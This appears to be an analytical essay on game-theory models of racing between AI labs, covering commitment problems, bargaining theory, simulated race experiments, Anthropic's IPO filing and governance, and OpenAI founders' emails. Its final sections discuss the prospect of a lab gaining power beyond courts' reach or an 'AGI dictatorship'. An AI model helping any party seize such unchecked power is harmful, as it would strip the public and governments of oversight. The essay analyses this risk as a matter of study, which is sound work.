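When A slows, B's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds. B then has less to gain from extra speed and more to lose from making its AI dangerous, because its AI will now probably win. B does best by slowing to 15.5%. Slowing leaves A worse off if B keeps its speed, but better off if B slows too.

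The commitment has to be credible because A will be tempted to break it. Once B has slowed to 15.5%, A would do best to go back up to about 18%. If B expects that, it has little reason to slow. A public promise that a lab can drop once its rival slows would therefore achieve much less than one that an outsider can enforce.

The example also shows why labs might be slow to volunteer. B gains far more from A's commitment than A does, so each lab would rather the other went first. A gains only 0.02, and the example ignores the profits A would lose by finishing later, which could easily exceed that gain. B also has little reason to slow in response, since doing so raises its payoff only from 0.37 to 0.38. A lab that stayed fast after a rival slowed would therefore not necessarily be rejecting cooperation on principle. Chicago's result is that firms can sometimes benefit from committing.

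### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The same thing happens when the example has more labs. With three labs, each would spend 25% on speed and expect exactly zero from the race. With five, each would spend 29% and expect −0.14, so all five would be better off if nobody built the AI. But each lab stays in the race because a lab that quit alone would still face the danger from the other four and would expect −0.27.

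*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. Suppose a lab believes that if it doesn't deploy now, its rival will, and that the risk of catastrophe is 50% either way. The expected loss from catastrophe is then the same whether or not the lab deploys, so only the advantage of being first affects its decision, however terrible the catastrophe would be. This depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. If the lab thought its rival was more careful, or that its own delay would give both of them time for safety work, the severity of the catastrophe would affect its decision.

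These results could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They could sincerely think that the race is bad for their own company and still be right not to drop out on their own. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure on each of them, so a call for regulation isn't necessarily public-spirited. That fits the weak claim that the labs want to slow down together but cannot.

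Obvious remedies such as limiting computing power may not reliably make AGI safer. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put them into safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could backfire. Above it, extra resources increase the risk. It isn't obvious whether an industry with three leaders and several close followers is above or below that size.

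Merging firms reduces the pressure to be first, but that pressure is only part of the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest between labs from two other causes of racing, the preference for earlier rewards and the danger each lab imposes on others. A single merged lab would have no rival to beat, but it would still want its profits soon. Another possibility, suggested in the Chicago paper, is a cautious public AI project whose presence could make private firms more cautious.

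Better safety techniques may not help much either. Suppose a discovery halves the risk of disaster at any given level of spending on speed in the two-lab example. Each lab then doubles its spending on speed, from 20% to 40%, and the risk stays at 20%. The offset is exact only because the example is so simple, but labs in a race generally have a reason to spend more on speed when it becomes safer.

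### Why extra rivals might make labs more careful

A year earlier, Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote the Chicago paper, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in his *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, which helps the player win. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted technology that anyone develops.

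A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore weakens itself without making anyone safer. In equilibrium all players are equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player who values winning most. Polborn illustrates the range of attitudes to risk with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton at first thought that accepting Nazi rule was better than taking any chance of ending humanity. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million. In Polborn's model, even Compton's first position would have protected nobody if a rival had been willing to go ahead.

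Adding rivals can reduce the danger in this model because a slight advantage then raises a player's chance of winning by less. If N players are level, this effect is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. The extra players don't add a separate chance of catastrophe, because the risk depends only on the most dangerous technology. By Polborn's formula, recklessness peaks at two players if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is ten times the loss, five players are more reckless than two.

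So whether more competitors increase the danger depends on how AI would cause a disaster and how much winning is worth. Polborn's model is the better guide if every lab's system is deployed and the least restricted one determines the outcome for everyone, while the Chicago model is better if the first lab to reach AGI determines it. In both models, a single lab that restrains itself when its rivals won't react gives up a good deal and improves safety little or not at all.

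In Polborn's model, complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, but safer equilibria may also exist. Labs might move to a safer one simply by agreeing on a standard, just as players in a stag hunt can cooperate if they trust each other. But when a tiny advantage almost guarantees victory, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, however small the prize, so such an agreement can't work. Recursive self-improvement would make tiny advantages more decisive, so it would make a voluntary standard less likely even if it added no danger of its own.

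### When labs can respond to each other

The models described so far let each lab choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and watch each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's capabilities can. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold.

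Suppose that a firm's own racing adds 40 percentage points a year to its profit growth, that its rival's racing takes away 20, and that the safety threshold rises at half of racing speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both pace, by keeping level with the threshold, profits grow by 10%. Joint racing therefore adds 10 points of growth, so the firms race if the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to less than 10% a year.

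Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A leading firm that paces gives up half of the 40 points that it gets from its own racing. It won't slow down for that rival unless the risk is above 20% a year. So there are three cases:

- Below 10%, the firms race and neither wants a deal, as in deadlock.
- Between 10% and 20%, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
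- Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not.

In general, the limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed, α is the profit growth a firm gains from its own racing, and β is the profit growth it loses when its rival races. The gap between the limits is (1 − g)β. If a firm's racing took no profit growth from its rival, β would be zero and the firms could never get stuck in a race that both disliked.

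Faster safety research helps in this model, unlike in the simple two-lab example, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold each other to the threshold, while the labs in the example use their safety gains to go faster. If the threshold rose at three quarters of racing speed, the two limits would fall to 5% and 10%, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. But if danger grows in proportion to how far the firms are above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as racing.

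When the firms start unequal, pacing requires more of the leader. A leader near the safety threshold slows or stops while the follower races to catch up, and then both pace together. If capability is already too far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing and preserve its lead. Pacing may therefore no longer be an option if labs wait until their models are far ahead of safety research.

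When firms can respond to each other, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, as the previous section explained. In the example above, a firm that could hide its work for six months would build a lead worth three months of racing before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can instead make a race more dangerous, because in their model a team that discovers a close rival can only protect itself by cutting corners. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if labs can respond to what they learn by changing speed, and more likely to hurt if they learn it when the race is almost over and they have one decision left.

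### When careless developers bear their own risk

In all of these models a disaster hits everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and co-authors, instead assumes that a disaster hits only the developer that caused it. Developers move towards a breakthrough in rounds. Safe developers spend money on precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

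Han's models are evolutionary, which means that players copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating the best move, so successful strategies spread. In a more recent version by Fernández Domingos and Han, the risk for a winner that always acts unsafely is 10%, 60% or 90%. At 10%, always being unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. At 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

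Higher risk can therefore make players careful without any agreement, because careless players hurt themselves. This conclusion applies to accidents that mostly damage the lab responsible, such as a faulty product that drives away customers, but not to a catastrophe that harms everyone.

### What people do in simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han also had people play this game, in the experiment described in the previous section. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and recorded 173 races between pairs. The races lasted nine or ten rounds on average. The player who moved furthest won 100 units of game money, worth £2. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback.

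Players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The payoffs help to explain why the risk made so little difference, since the incentive to make a single unsafe move was nearly the same in every group. Against an opponent who plays safe in all nine rounds, a player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, which is worth about 109 units at the lowest risk and 99 at the highest, after allowing for the risk of a setback.

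Even the small difference between the groups is hard to interpret. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 67 of its 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Once they accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences in play after the first round were no longer statistically significant.

The evidence for copying is stronger, though it depends on the method. In one analysis, a player who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe if the opponent had just played unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the odds rose by only a third and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, the finding that gave the paper its title, is weaker. Being behind made unsafe play significantly more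 likely only when both players had just played safe, and only in one version of the analysis. Players' general appetite for gambling, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to leading language models and added a version with more than two companies. The AI players tended towards extreme policies and varied less than people did, which makes them a poor substitute for people in such experiments.

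Role-playing games offer more realism but less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies developing powerful AI. The sessions ran from 2020 to 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked on AI or were training to.

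The companies generally ended up racing each other. Players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government took over a company or partnered with it. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, teams found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which fits poorly with models in which one winner takes the whole prize.

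These are the impressions of three facilitators who helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so words like "often" aren't based on a count. The players came largely from circles already interested in AI risk, and the game cast them as rivals from the start. The game offers some evidence of how informed people behave once they are in a race, but little evidence of whether real companies would choose to enter one.

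## When would a firm rather race than make a deal?

In most of the models above, labs race although all of them would be better off holding back together. The strong claim goes further and holds that a firm would turn down a slowdown even if it could trust its rivals to keep to it. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Racing adds little danger, or other people would suffer most of the damage.
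2. The firm has a good chance of winning.
3. Winning alone is worth much more than a share of a joint success.
4. Nobody could credibly promise the firm enough to make up for giving up its chance to win.
5. The people who decide for the firm want it to win on these terms.

The firm's beliefs about the first three premises are what matter to its choice. Each premise can be more or less true, and the two-lab example shows roughly how true each has to be before racing beats a deal.

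### Why rivals should be able to agree

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about war. Fighting is costly, so two states should prefer to settle on the likely result beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that leaves each with at least $31. Such splits exist because a deal saves the $40 that the war would waste.

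In a race between labs, the extra risk of disaster plays the part of the cost of war. In the earlier deadlock example, the risk of disaster was 1% if both labs held back and 5% if both raced, and a disaster cost each lab 200. A joint race was worth 37.5 to each lab and joint restraint only 27.7, because each earned just 30 from a shared market. If they could split the whole prize of 100, each would get 50, and restraint would be worth

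0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 200 = 47.5.

The deal now beats the race. Racing comes out ahead only if each lab's share falls below about 40.

Fearon thinks scholars are wrong to assume that rational states can be in deadlock. This is nearly the opposite of the advice in Oye's study, which is to suspect deadlock first. In Fearon's model, both sides always prefer some deal to fighting, provided they can divide the prize, don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and recognise that there is one true probability of victory. Anyone who thinks the labs are in deadlock should therefore be able to say which condition fails.

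The next table shows the smallest share of the prize that would make a lab prefer restraint, depending on how likely it thinks it is to win. The low risks come from the deadlock example, and the high risks (5% if both labs hold back and 30% if both race) come from the original prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of winning, as the lab sees it | Value of racing at low risk | Share it needs | Value of racing at high risk | Share it needs |
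|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 11 | −46 | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 40 | −25 | 0 |
| 80% | 66 | 69 | −4 | 6 |
| 100% | 85 | 88 | 10 | 21 |

When risk is low, two labs that each believe they have an 80% chance of winning would each need a share of 69 to accept a deal, so no split of the available 100 can satisfy both. When risk is high, two evenly matched labs should accept a deal even if it earns them nothing, because that outcome is worth −10 to each, compared with −25 if they both race. Even a lab that was certain of winning would then accept a share of 21.

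So the strong claim is most plausible when firms see little danger in racing. Even then, it holds only if the prize shrinks when firms share it or if firms overrate their chances of winning. At the high risks, both would have to be true.

### How much danger does a firm have to see?

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than Amodei's own estimate.

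That number is above the 9% at which the labs in the deadlock example would start to prefer a slowdown. But that threshold depends on how much danger a slowdown would remove, so the number alone doesn't defeat the strong claim. Suppose the risk is 25% whether or not the labs slow down. A joint race is then worth −12.5 to each lab, while a joint slowdown, with 30 for each lab, is worth −27.5, so both race. An executive who thinks AI is very dangerous but that slowing down wouldn't help has as much reason to race as one who sees no danger. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is therefore better evidence against deadlock, at least in his own case, than his estimate of the risk.

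The other half of the first premise, that outsiders would suffer most of the damage, is easier to defend. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the victims would bear whatever it and its insurers couldn't pay. A firm that counted only its own losses could therefore prefer to race even if its executives, who would also have to live with the damage, would not want it to.

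### When both labs expect to win

In the low-risk example with the whole prize to divide, the labs can make a deal as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than about 121%. If each lab thinks it has a 55% chance, they are overconfident, but not by enough to prevent a deal. If each thinks it has a 65% chance, no division will satisfy both.

In Fearon's extreme case of mutual optimism in the $100 example, each side is sure it will win, so each expects war to be worth $80 and neither will accept less. Leaders might reach such a view through wishful thinking, or because war is complicated and their analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon doesn't count either as fully rational. Two rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds, so a rational disagreement must come from private information, facts that only one side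 knows.

Labs have plenty of private information because they test models internally before anyone else sees them. Suppose two labs appear equally advanced, but each has secretly found a better training method. Each reasonably concludes that it is ahead. Sharing what they know would correct the mistake, but a lab that wants a large share in a deal has a reason to exaggerate its progress, so its rival won't believe what it says. Proving the claim might mean revealing the method, which would give away the advantage that the lab was using to justify a larger share.

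A lab can also misrepresent how willing it is to race. If it seems happy to keep racing, its rivals may offer it better terms. Tough talk from an executive is therefore weak evidence that the firm doesn't want a deal. A firm's statement that it would pause if everyone else did is also weak evidence that it wants one.

Racing reveals some of this information, because each release shows the other labs roughly where its developer stands. Their beliefs should then converge and a deal should become easier, unless the release that shows who is ahead also gives that lab a decisive lead. An outside evaluator with access to several labs might establish who is ahead sooner, without exposing any lab's methods.

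Bad judgement is harder to fix than secrecy. People who found AI companies are probably more optimistic than most about their own chances, since pessimists would be less likely to start one. When the risk is low, two such founders could refuse an equal split of the whole prize even after seeing all the same data.

### Does the prize shrink when labs share it?

The table assumes that the labs can divide the full 100, but a slowdown could reduce that total, because two competing sellers would undercut each other's prices, which a single winner wouldn't have to do, and because slower progress postpones sales. In the low-risk example, if less than about 80 is left to share, no division makes both labs better off than racing, whichever lab is ahead. If the risk of a joint race is 10% instead of 5%, that threshold falls to 55.

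The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list the costs of peace as another reason rivals fight. For a lab, these costs include computers it must pay for even when they sit idle. If idle computers cost each lab more than 10 in the low-risk example, even an equal split of the whole prize would be worse than racing.

Those costs are large. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion. That includes about $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, by the count in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could be in default on others and have to repay debts early. Before it went public, the company had raised $141 billion and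 still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The remaining money would cover about a sixth of the commitments. A long pause would be very expensive for a company in this position. Pacing would cost it much less, because it could keep selling its existing models and using its computers to run them.

The value of winning is also uncertain. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argued that frontier models lose their value within months and perform so similarly that they are nearly commodities. Chinese and open-source developers give similar models away. If cheap rivals cut the value of winning and the value of sharing by 60% each, a joint race in the low-risk example would be worth 9 to each lab and a joint slowdown 9.9. The labs would then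 prefer to slow down, because the prize would have shrunk while the danger stayed the same. But the developers of the cheap models might not slow down with them, which would make the deal less safe.

Anthropic told its investors something different. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Mills likewise reports that Anthropic acknowledged its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. If leads do compound in this way, the winner could gain far more than today's profits suggest, and the third premise would be much stronger.

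Labs could in principle share even that prize by buying stakes in each other. Google already owns non-voting shares in Anthropic (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026), so it would gain something if Anthropic won, which should make losing less frightening. But Google has kept racing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

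### Can labs share first place?

Only one lab can be first, even if rivals divide the profits. Fearon lists a prize that can't be divided as the third reason bargains fail, after private information and commitment problems, in which a deal fails because a party can't be trusted to keep it once its position improves. He finds this third reason the least convincing because rivals usually have other things to trade. If they don't, they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts without a war.

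Suppose two labs toss a coin for the right to build the most powerful AI, slowly and alone. Before the toss, each lab has an even chance at the whole prize and faces a 1% risk of disaster. Its expected payoff is 47.5, the same as from an even split, so both labs should agree to the toss. Afterward, the loser expects −2 if it keeps its word and 37.5 if it restarts the race. The toss is a fair way to share an indivisible prize, but the loser has no reason to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues similarly that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war.

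This matters for the strong claim because a commitment problem isn't deadlock. Both labs wanted the coin toss but couldn't agree to it because nobody could hold the loser to the result. An enforcer could have made both better off. An outside observer, though, can't tell whether two labs have failed to make a deal because they can't trust each other or because they don't want one.

### Why leaders and laggards want different terms

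The labs in the examples so far have mostly been evenly matched. Suppose instead that both agree that the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the follower 20%. At low risk, racing is worth 66 to the leader and 9 to the follower. To accept a deal, the leader needs a share of at least 69 and the follower at least 11, so both gain from any split between 69–31 and 89–11.

The leader would refuse an even split but accept an 80–20 split, which is worth 77 to the leader and 18 to the follower. In this example, both labs would always accept a split in proportion to their chances of winning, as long as they agree on those chances.

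Real labs would bargain mainly over rules, which also affect how the prize is divided. If a deal capped capability at a fixed level, followers could catch up while the leader waited, and the split would become more even. A common limit on the speed of improvement preserves the leader's advantage, so a leader should prefer it. Followers might accept that limit if the alternative were a race they expected to lose. They would be more likely to hold out for a cap, or for access to the leader's technology, if they thought they were about to catch up.

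Even when both labs agree on how to split the prize, the leader may worry that the deal won't last. Suppose a slowdown would let the follower catch up before they divided the prize, and the follower promises the leader 70 in return for slowing down. Both labs prefer this deal to racing now. The leader's 70 is worth 67 to it, compared with 66 from racing, and the follower's remaining 30 is worth 28 to it, three times what it expects from racing. But once the follower has caught up, it could get 37.5 by racing, so it would have a strong reason to break its promise or demand better terms. The leader expects this, so it races while it is still ahead.

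Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war against a rising one because the rising state can't commit to not using its future strength. The shift in power alone isn't enough to cause the war, since the rising state would gladly make concessions to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but nobody can make it keep them later. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to states competing over advanced AI and gives commitment problems more weight than private information.

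Labs could remedy this by slowing down in a way that keeps their relative positions stable, or by making the payments as they go, so that the leader doesn't have to wait for its reward until it has lost its bargaining power. Two American companies can also go to court to enforce a contract, whereas Fearon's states have no authority above them to do so. The fourth premise therefore looks weak when the prize is purely commercial.

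### Why political power is hard to trade

Political power, the ability to make or block rules that bind others, is harder to bargain over because whoever holds enough of it can rewrite the bargain. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) starts from the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts should reach the arrangement that creates the most value, whoever owns what at the start. Applied to politics, the theorem would imply that rulers choose policies that make society as rich as possible and then take a cut.

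Many rulers keep policies that make their countries poorer. Acemoglu's explanation is that the state enforces most contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. This creates a commitment problem on both sides. Rulers who keep their power can't commit to not using it later. If they give it up in return for a pension, the citizens can't commit to keep paying, because the former rulers no longer have the power to make them.

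A lab may race rather than make a deal if it can't count on the other side to keep its promises. Suppose Lab A promises Lab B half the profits and an equal say over how people use the technology, and then A wins the race. If A breaks the promise, B can sue as long as the courts can enforce a ruling against A. But if A's AI is powerful enough to let it defy or control the government, B can't enforce the promise. A would face a similar problem if the government asked it to give up its lead in exchange for years of public contracts. Once the lead is gone, A has little to bargain with if a later government cancels the contracts.

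Anthropic has particular reason to worry about whether the government would keep its side of a deal. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a national security risk. A federal district court called the government's actions retaliatory in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, as Nolan recounts. Courts can hold a government to its obligations, but a company can't be sure that they will.

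Reputation can partly replace enforcement. A ruler who deals with the same citizens year after year may keep promises to avoid losing their future cooperation. In Acemoglu's model, this works only while there isn't too much to seize at once, because a large enough gain outweighs losing that cooperation. A lab that expects AI to put it permanently ahead is like a ruler who could seize a very large amount. A laboratory test reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* gives some support to the broader theory. People reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if that required one player to hand power to another.

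The fourth premise is therefore strongest if the winner would gain power beyond the reach of any court. But this is still a commitment problem, and a lab might much prefer a guaranteed half of that power to a gamble on all or nothing. A government might be able to solve the problem, without the labs having to trust each other, by making sure that no company ever got the power. Suppose 60 of the prize is profit, which the labs can split by contract, and 40 is political power that only a sole winner can have. A deal gives each lab 30, and at low risk both prefer to race, as in the original deadlock. If the government ruled out the political power, a joint race would be worth only 18.5 to each lab, and the deal would still be worth 27.7. Both labs would then want the deal without being offered anything extra. Whether companies actually seek that kind of power is a separate question.

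### Who decides for the firm?

A lab in these examples has a single set of beliefs and payoffs, but the founders, directors, investors and staff of a real company may want different things. Similarly, a state's leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while its soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon sets this complication aside, though he thinks it is very important in practice.

In the high-risk example with 30 for each lab in a joint slowdown, a founder who counts the full loss of 200 from a disaster strongly prefers the slowdown, at 18.5 against −25 for a joint race. An investor who counts only the money invested in the lab expects 28.5 from the slowdown and 35 from the race, and so prefers to race, even though the two agree on every fact. If investors control the company, it is in deadlock with any rival whose investors have the same preference, even if its founder favors a slowdown.

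Anthropic set up its shares so that outside investors wouldn't have this control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Voting power is arranged as follows:

- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust**, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board.
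- **The seven co-founders** hold a single share through a joint company. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- **Public shareholders** divide the other 49.9%.
- **Business partners** such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes.
- **Employees** receive a special class of shares that can vote only on certain limited matters.

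The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders. But if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote, Lichtenberg explains, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public votes. A disagreement among the founders about a slowdown could therefore let outside investors decide a shareholder vote on it. Managers and directors, however, make most decisions about training and release without a shareholder vote.

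This structure would make it hard for Anthropic's leaders to argue that shareholders had forced them to race, but it doesn't show that they want to slow down. Founders with secure control can put safety ahead of profit, but they can also put winning ahead of both. The trust might restrain them, but Mowshowitz thinks it is designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

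The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The investment bank Needham set a target price of $150 a share on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). At that price, each founder's holding would be worth about $36 billion, or about $7 billion after the pledge. Another few billion dollars would probably change the founders' lives very little, so a founder who still wants to win may care more about influence, or about being the one who gets AI right, than about money.

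Staff may be more sensitive to the share price. Dina reports that Anthropic allowed them to sell 10% of their shares that day, so most of their wealth still depended on the company's future. That gives them a financial reason to dislike a slowdown that hurts Anthropic in particular, and less reason to dislike one that applies to every lab. The statement in which more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for a coordinated effort is consistent with this financial motive, but also with a sincere fear of the technology.

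Investors without votes can still put pressure on a lab by refusing to buy more of its shares or lend it more money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than it has already ordered. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market, and a record third of the country's wealth, depended on the AI boom. People who own shares in all the leading labs gain little when one of them beats another, so they have little reason to want a race for its own sake, but they have reason to fear any slowdown that brings the whole market down.

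Other labs' leaders may have less freedom to slow down than Anthropic's founders. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who would keep bringing in money. It concludes that governments shouldn't rely on any plan that needs a lab leader's consent. But closing a company is much more drastic than joining an industry-wide slowdown, so investors might tolerate a slowdown even if they would fight a shutdown.

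Anthropic endorsed a slowdown on the condition that its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the terms. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted in June that the endorsement came only days after the company had filed confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused Anthropic of advertising its products by calling them dangerous. By October, in Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, it was telling investors that it wouldn't pace its development unless the whole industry did. A firm would take that position whether it wanted a deal and couldn't get one or expected never to have to honour one.

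Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a harder test for investors: whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's revenue is still growing fast, so its founders and trustees have not yet faced that test with sales falling.

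## Do AI companies seek political power instead of agreement?

A company has the most reason to refuse a deal if winning would give it power that no court could check. Critics of the AI companies often run three claims about power together:

- Companies lobby for rules that favour them.
- Companies capture their regulators, so that rules meant to restrain them end up serving them.
- The company that wins the race could overpower a government or replace it.

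Only the last of these would make a deal impossible. A company that lobbies or has captured its regulator still needs a government to make and enforce the rules. It could ask that government to enforce a slowdown on its rivals and itself.

### Who makes each claim

Nobody seriously disputes that AI companies try to influence politics. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending on the 2026 elections to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. Anthropic announced its own $20 million political donation in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

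Several kinds of critics accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar", accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. The chipmaker Nvidia had made a similar accusation that summer, according to Fortune (2025). Some people who want stricter AI regulation also make this accusation.

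The claim about replacing governments is harder to find in print. Gautam Mukunda comes closest in a Bloomberg column, published in The Star as *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. He argues that the labs are competing for power with each other and with the state, and that a company with a monopoly on AI might be the most powerful in history. But he infers this ambition from the labs' spending and behavior, and he quotes no executive who wants to govern. People who ran a lab have raised the possibility that whoever controls one could become a dictator, but as something they feared.

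### What OpenAI's founders feared

Those words are in emails that surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. OpenAI (2024) chose which emails to publish in its own defense. The most important one also appears, with almost identical wording, in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a newsletter post that reproduces court documents.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, and said they would support all regulation. Musk also worried about Google, writing in 2016 that its lab, DeepMind, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, according to Tom's Hardware's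 *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk demanded majority ownership and the job of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that his influence would quickly fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

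On September 20, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that this structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

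So by 2017 the people building OpenAI thought that whoever controlled AGI might be able to rule through it, but the emails don't show any of them planning to do so. Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman doubted him, but they had their own stake in the negotiation and admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions.

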